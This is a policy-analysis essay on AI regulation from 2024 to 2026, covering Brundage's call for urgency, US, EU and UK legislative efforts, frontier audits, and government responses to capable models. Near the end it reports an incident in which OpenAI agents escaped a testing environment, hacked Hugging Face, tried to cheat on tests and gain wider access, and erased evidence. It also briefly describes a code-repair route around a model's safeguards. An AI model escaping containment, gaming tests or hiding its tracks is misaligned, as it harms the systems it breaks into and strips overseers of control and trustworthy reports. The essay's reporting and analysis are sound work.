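Federal proposals became more serious in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the task force behind the House report, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework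 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The audit requirement would go further than either state law.

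A Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A duty of care would address the liability question in Brundage's post. The administration has preferred the voluntary arrangement for national security assessments that Trump created by executive order in June.

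None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### The European code and the British bill

Only the European milestone turned out roughly as Brundage hoped. The EU's AI Act already imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice was to explain how to meet them. Brundage submitted comments on the code's second draft in January 2025. In the subtitle of the post with those comments, Brundage called the most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies", but added that this didn't mean all was well.

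The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, secure their models' weights, bring in outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also apply to companies that did not sign, such as Meta.

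Whether the code is "well-designed" is less certain. Caputo points to a weakness in the underlying Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That test suits models whose ability comes from ever larger initial training. Reasoning models such as o3 also gain ability from the computing they use while answering, which the threshold doesn't count. The gap is manageable if regulators notice it, because the Commission can designate models on other grounds.

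The UK AI bill, the remaining milestone, never appeared. At the start of 2025, Caputo wrote that the British government had promised to pass a law on frontier AI that year. In February 2026, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, complained that ministers had produced neither a draft nor a consultation. His briefing, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), notes that the government had said frontier AI might need legislation. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

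As pressure grew in the autumn, the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Within days he told an audience at his party's conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

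Narayan's reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese interviewed, said this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban, and Buyers knew of nothing in British law "framed specifically at frontier models". On 28 September, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded the official position that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

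On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous development or release.

Twelve days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in Parliament. Burnham called it the start of "a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that benefits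 the public.

The statement also cited the latest budget's £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI. That is far more than CAISI's $10 million, though it pays for much more than testing. The statement did not include an AI bill.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the British government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Reaching agreement could take a long time. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump told a United Nations meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global standards at the same meeting.

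## Whether a sense of urgency moves policymakers

The deadline in Brundage's essay rests on his view, stated two months earlier, that governments act on AI only when they think it is urgent. He hadn't always given urgency so much weight. While still at OpenAI, he wrote *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022) for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. He argued that they were probably spending too much effort on predicting when AGI would arrive.

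### Brundage's change of mind

In 2022 he mainly argued that the date made little difference to what people should do. One year versus a hundred would matter, but within a more realistic range, he thought companies should assess their models' risks more rigorously, competent people should go into government, and "serious AI regulation" should begin, all as quickly as possible.

Brundage also doubted that better forecasts would persuade many more people. Official reports and surveys of AI researchers already treated AGI this century as plausible, and he thought slightly better ones would not persuade anyone who had dismissed these. He considered existing AI alarming enough for any policymaker who needed to be alarmed. Foresight had not helped him much in practice either. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022,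 but they still had to study each system's risks when it appeared.

When Brundage posted this on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2022, readers objected that some choices depend on when AGI will arrive. If there is an even chance of AGI within 20 years, a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is worth less than half as much, and a very expensive project may be worth paying for only if AGI is close. Brundage conceded that he should have mentioned such cases, but he thought AI policy work depended less on timing.

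By October 2024 Brundage had changed his mind about persuasion. In his post about leaving OpenAI, he wrote that most policymakers "won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent". His example was COVID, which came after many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

The two positions are compatible, because the date of AGI may have little effect on what a government should do but a large effect on whether it acts at all. The COVID example supports Brundage's claim that policymakers need to feel urgency, but it counts against his hope that a good explanation can make them feel it. Many of the people who had warned about pandemics were scientists with no commercial interest, and they had explained the danger clearly, but governments acted only when the virus arrived.

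Brundage thought an explanation from outside industry had a better chance of being believed, because people often dismiss a company's talk of rapid progress as hype. He planned to rely on measurements of what AI can do, extrapolations from them, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve. He also saw that forecasting might become very rigorous while governments stayed slow. He wanted to study why some threats come to seem urgent and others don't, and listed pandemics, the rise of Hitler and climate change as cases.

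### How people received the essay

*Time's Up for AI Policy* seems to have drawn few direct replies. The closest was Brundage's bet with Gary Marcus, which didn't address the politics. But others wrote about the same question that winter, and several disagreed with what Brundage wanted to do about it.

Three legal scholars, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024), took the position closest to Brundage's. Three days after the announcement of o3, they wrote in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* that AI of its kind "demands immediate regulatory action". They wanted Congress to stop debating whether AGI would arrive and start preparing for it. They noted that Sam Altman had said days earlier that he would prefer a federal testing framework before releasing another reasoning model. Their case relies heavily on o3's ARC-AGI-1 score, though they report Chollet's caveat that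 o3 was not yet AGI.

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a forum post of January 2025, assumes the same short timelines but gives very different advice. With Trump in office and AGI perhaps less than five years away, it considers work with the EU and Britain less likely to succeed, along with a national law modelled on SB 1047, a failed California safety bill. It recommends talking to right-leaning audiences, getting to know people in the new administration and taking jobs at leading AI companies. This is a difficulty for Brundage because, if only months are left, a comprehensive law from Congress may be the slowest option. The post was too pessimistic about the European code but right about Congress in 2025.

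Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, made the best argument against the essay's approach 17 days before the essay came out. He thought safety advocates had already tried urgency and done badly. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) judged the opening that ChatGPT gave them in late 2022 "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". To justify strict rules on future AI, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios, and policymakers remembered those scenarios without the caveats. When evidence then suggested that current AI gave only limited help with making pathogens, advocates who had stressed that danger lost credibility. The rules also imposed immediate costs for later benefits, which made it easy for opponents to organise.

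Leicht would have used the opening for institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which few people opposed and could give trusted advice once the dangers became concrete. He admits that this works only if AI's harms grow fairly smoothly, with medium-sized accidents before any catastrophe. Someone who expects a sudden jump has more reason to push for everything immediately. Brundage's essay doesn't establish which is more likely, though his forecast of rapid, broad progress leaves less time to wait. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) later proposed a plan close to Leicht's, in which the government avoids overregulation in the short term and builds up its ability to act.

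Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with Brundage about how much time there is. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what AI can do from how fast people put it to use. Organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity, and that takes decades. They conclude that governments have time, and should use it to make society resilient to whatever goes wrong instead of relying on drastic measures against superintelligence.

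Brundage answered this view a year later in *The Launch of AVERI*. He pointed out that electricity and the Internet were normal technologies too, and that whole industries grew up to make them safe. Whatever one thinks of AI, he wrote, companies shouldn't "check their own homework". That is a good argument for inspections, but it concedes the point about urgency, because independent testing of electrical goods did not have to be in place within a year. A better reply would be that some dangers can arrive before AI is widely adopted. A few people with a capable model can attack a computer network even if most offices have hardly changed how they work.

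Urgency can also mislead the people who feel it. The forum post *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon promising projects because the benefits would not peak until 2029, then spend months finding a quicker but worse one. Brundage's advice not to plan for influence "several years from now" encourages this mistake. The advice suits someone who can brief a senator next week, but not a student who would be more useful after three more years of training.

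### "Triage" in early 2026

Brundage had demanded comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. In early 2026, he quoted that demand in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* and wrote that "we are running well behind on that goal".

Brundage now wants to "80/20" the problem, averting 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort he would have wanted if AI had advanced more slowly and governments had started sooner. The figures are shorthand, not estimates, and he isn't sure that even this much is possible. The worst cases he wants to prevent are an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by AI, and lasting global totalitarianism. He thinks the world probably can't avoid every disaster of the next most severe kind, such as terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions, or decades of AI-backed dictatorship in a few countries.

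Brundage doesn't think failure is certain. Most people don't want to kill everyone, companies have some selfish reasons for caution, and AI can help with safety research. He also thinks making AI safe is easier than some people claim. But he worries that people in a hurry neglect precautions they could have taken, citing the chemical disaster at Bhopal and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

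Brundage lists four opportunities that 2025 used up:

- **Regulation.** Lawmakers weakened the best state bills under pressure from industry.
- **Preventing misuse.** Governments cut public health programmes when they could have ordered vaccines in advance or invested in far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for killing airborne germs. Hardly anyone had started systematically fixing flaws in open-source software before attackers with AI could find them.
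- **Safety research.** It stayed small and underfunded compared with research on making AI more capable, and companies withheld information that outside researchers needed.
- **Audits.** A year of rapid growth might have produced enough auditors to check many companies. There are now only enough for a few dozen at most, on a narrow set of risks.

Brundage writes that the AI regulations of 2025 "all have fatal flaws". California's SB 53 makes a company publish a safety policy "even if it's garbage", and New York's RAISE Act will add only that the policy must be detailed. Neither law requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its policy. The EU's rules are stronger, but he fears that American pressure will weaken their enforcement.

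Brundage is right about the missing checks, which matter most if a company is careless or dishonest. But "fatal" is too harsh, because the state laws also require reports of serious incidents, and journalists and legislators can attack a weak policy once a company has had to publish it. Brundage himself says that governance isn't starting from zero, though it is much closer to zero than most people realise.

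Brundage blames the failure on lobbying, new political action committees that fight AI regulation, and fatalism among insiders who tell each other that Congress is broken and nothing happens in an election year. He calls the fatalism self-fulfilling. He still sees urgency as the remedy, but wants it to come from more people. He asks AI company staff to brief policymakers and question their employers' lobbying, and he asks ordinary readers to talk about AI until politicians "feel the heat". In 2024 he had put his hopes mainly in credible evidence. His new advice implies that a politician can believe a problem is urgent and still give in to the people paying to stop a law.

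### The turn to audits

Brundage now devotes his effort to AVERI, which he co-founded in 2025 to promote what he calls frontier AI auditing. In these audits, outside experts get secure access to a company's non-public information, check whether its claims about safety and security are true, and compare its systems and practices with a standard. AVERI mostly aims to work out how audits should be done and to create demand for them, though it has planned some pilot audits.

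AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026), has 47 co-authors. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for auditing, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed AVERI's case for examining whole companies, not just individual models, in an April interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (2026). A company's released model can pass every test even if the company guards the model's weights badly or runs risky experiments on an unreleased model.

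Audits depend less on Congress than most of what Brundage asked for in 2024. An insurer can charge an unaudited company more, a hospital can refuse to buy from it, and investors can ask for a report before investing. Brundage also wants legal requirements, and suggests a body like the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal, but private demand for audits can grow even if politicians feel no urgency. However, a company that depends little on cautious customers, insurers or investors can ignore that demand, and it may be the kind of company that most needs an audit.

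The post that launched AVERI also contains some evidence against Brundage's 2024 theory. He asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny various technologies had received over time. By their scores, scrutiny usually either jumped after an accident that killed many people or rose very slowly over decades. He warns readers not to take the details seriously, and scores made up by AI systems are weak evidence. If the pattern is real, warnings alone have rarely produced fast action. AI is a partial exception, since its score rose from almost no scrutiny to some within about a decade.

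### May 2026: a model changes minds

The Trump administration had heard the case for urgency and rejected it. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to capture regulators. Officials who believe that are unlikely to trust a warning more because it comes from someone who has left OpenAI.

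In May 2026 the administration began discussing government review of powerful models before their release, a Biden-era idea it had mocked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and this explanation flatters the company's technology, but it fits what the government did next.

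On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattacks. Other parts of the order speed up the defence of federal computers and create a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, which is close to the work Brundage had complained nobody was doing. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

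Officials acted on the risk of cyberattacks, the one danger a model had just demonstrated, and the test for deciding which models qualify covers only that risk. Advocates had spent years warning about biological weapons and loss of control as well, and if their arguments had persuaded the White House, the test would probably have covered those dangers too.

Argument still mattered, because it had produced a plan that officials could adopt. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under its new name, CAISI, it renegotiated them and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. This is roughly what Leicht had predicted, since an institution that had survived years of weak support was ready when the government wanted it.

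Even then the order nearly failed. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR describes the final version as scaled back. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also reported little difference. The 12-day delay therefore seems to have changed little of the order's substance.

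Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that policymakers had become more open to acting but were at least a year behind the technology. He is not neutral, since he had been asking for such policies for years, but a year's delay is roughly consistent with Brundage's missed deadline.

### June 2026: haste

About ten days after the order, on a Friday evening, the government went much further and imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, which forced the company to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the events that triggered the controls began when Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials phoned Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to take the model offline, and they thought he wasn't taking the matter seriously.

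The method amounted to asking Fable to repair faulty code, which led it to identify weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Mowshowitz adds that older models could easily find the weaknesses in the demonstration, and that no company can remove this ability without making its model worse at writing secure code. He strongly opposed the shutdown, so the administration might describe the events differently. On his account, a report of a safeguard failure, a recent scare about the same family of models and a phone call that went badly were enough to bring about the shutdown, even though nobody had been harmed and the demonstration revealed no new ability.

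This is the clearest case in 2026 of officials acting as if time were short, and it isn't the kind of policy Brundage wanted. He had asked for durable rules that apply to every company, but Anthropic got a sudden order against its own products with no obvious way to comply. Officials who feel urgency but have no settled procedure may use whatever power is most readily available. Dean Ball, who also advises AVERI, called the limits on frontier releases "a bad state of affairs", in remarks that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June. Ball explained that a company earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so customers a government approves.

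### July 2026: an incident

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that the agents were trying to cheat on tests or get wider access to the Internet, and that some tried to erase the evidence. No one had told them to do this. One of the models was not yet on sale. *The Game Board has been Flipped* had suggested that warnings like this would become rarer as companies kept their best models in-house, but this warning came from inside a company.

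Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that safety experts had long said governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune that the attack should be a wake-up call about loss of control, a danger the June order had left out of its test.

Congress responded mostly with letters. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing and criticised OpenAI for apparently failing to notice the attack as it happened. Another letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer questions by 24 August. The campaign group Public Citizen published an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional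 Oversight*, in Tech Policy Press, asked lawmakers to consider compulsory incident reports, independent evaluations and checks on exceptionally capable models before release.

The FRONTIER Act reached the House within days of the news, but its sponsors had released a draft in June, so the incident can't explain it. The incident may have influenced the tougher Senate draft, which became public in September, though the timing alone doesn't show that. OpenAI itself called for shared standards in September, including standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *AI policy window* pointed to the abilities of the company's new Astra model and to early signs that AI was speeding up research.

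So a real break-in led to less government action than a model that had only shown it could help with one. That doesn't mean incidents matter less in general, because this one killed nobody and the White House had set up its voluntary reviews only weeks before. The response also fell mainly to Congress, which is far slower than a president signing an order. In June Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, had expected a leading federal AI bill to stall because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical as well. Both parties could therefore have reason to wait until after November even if they believed AI was dangerous.
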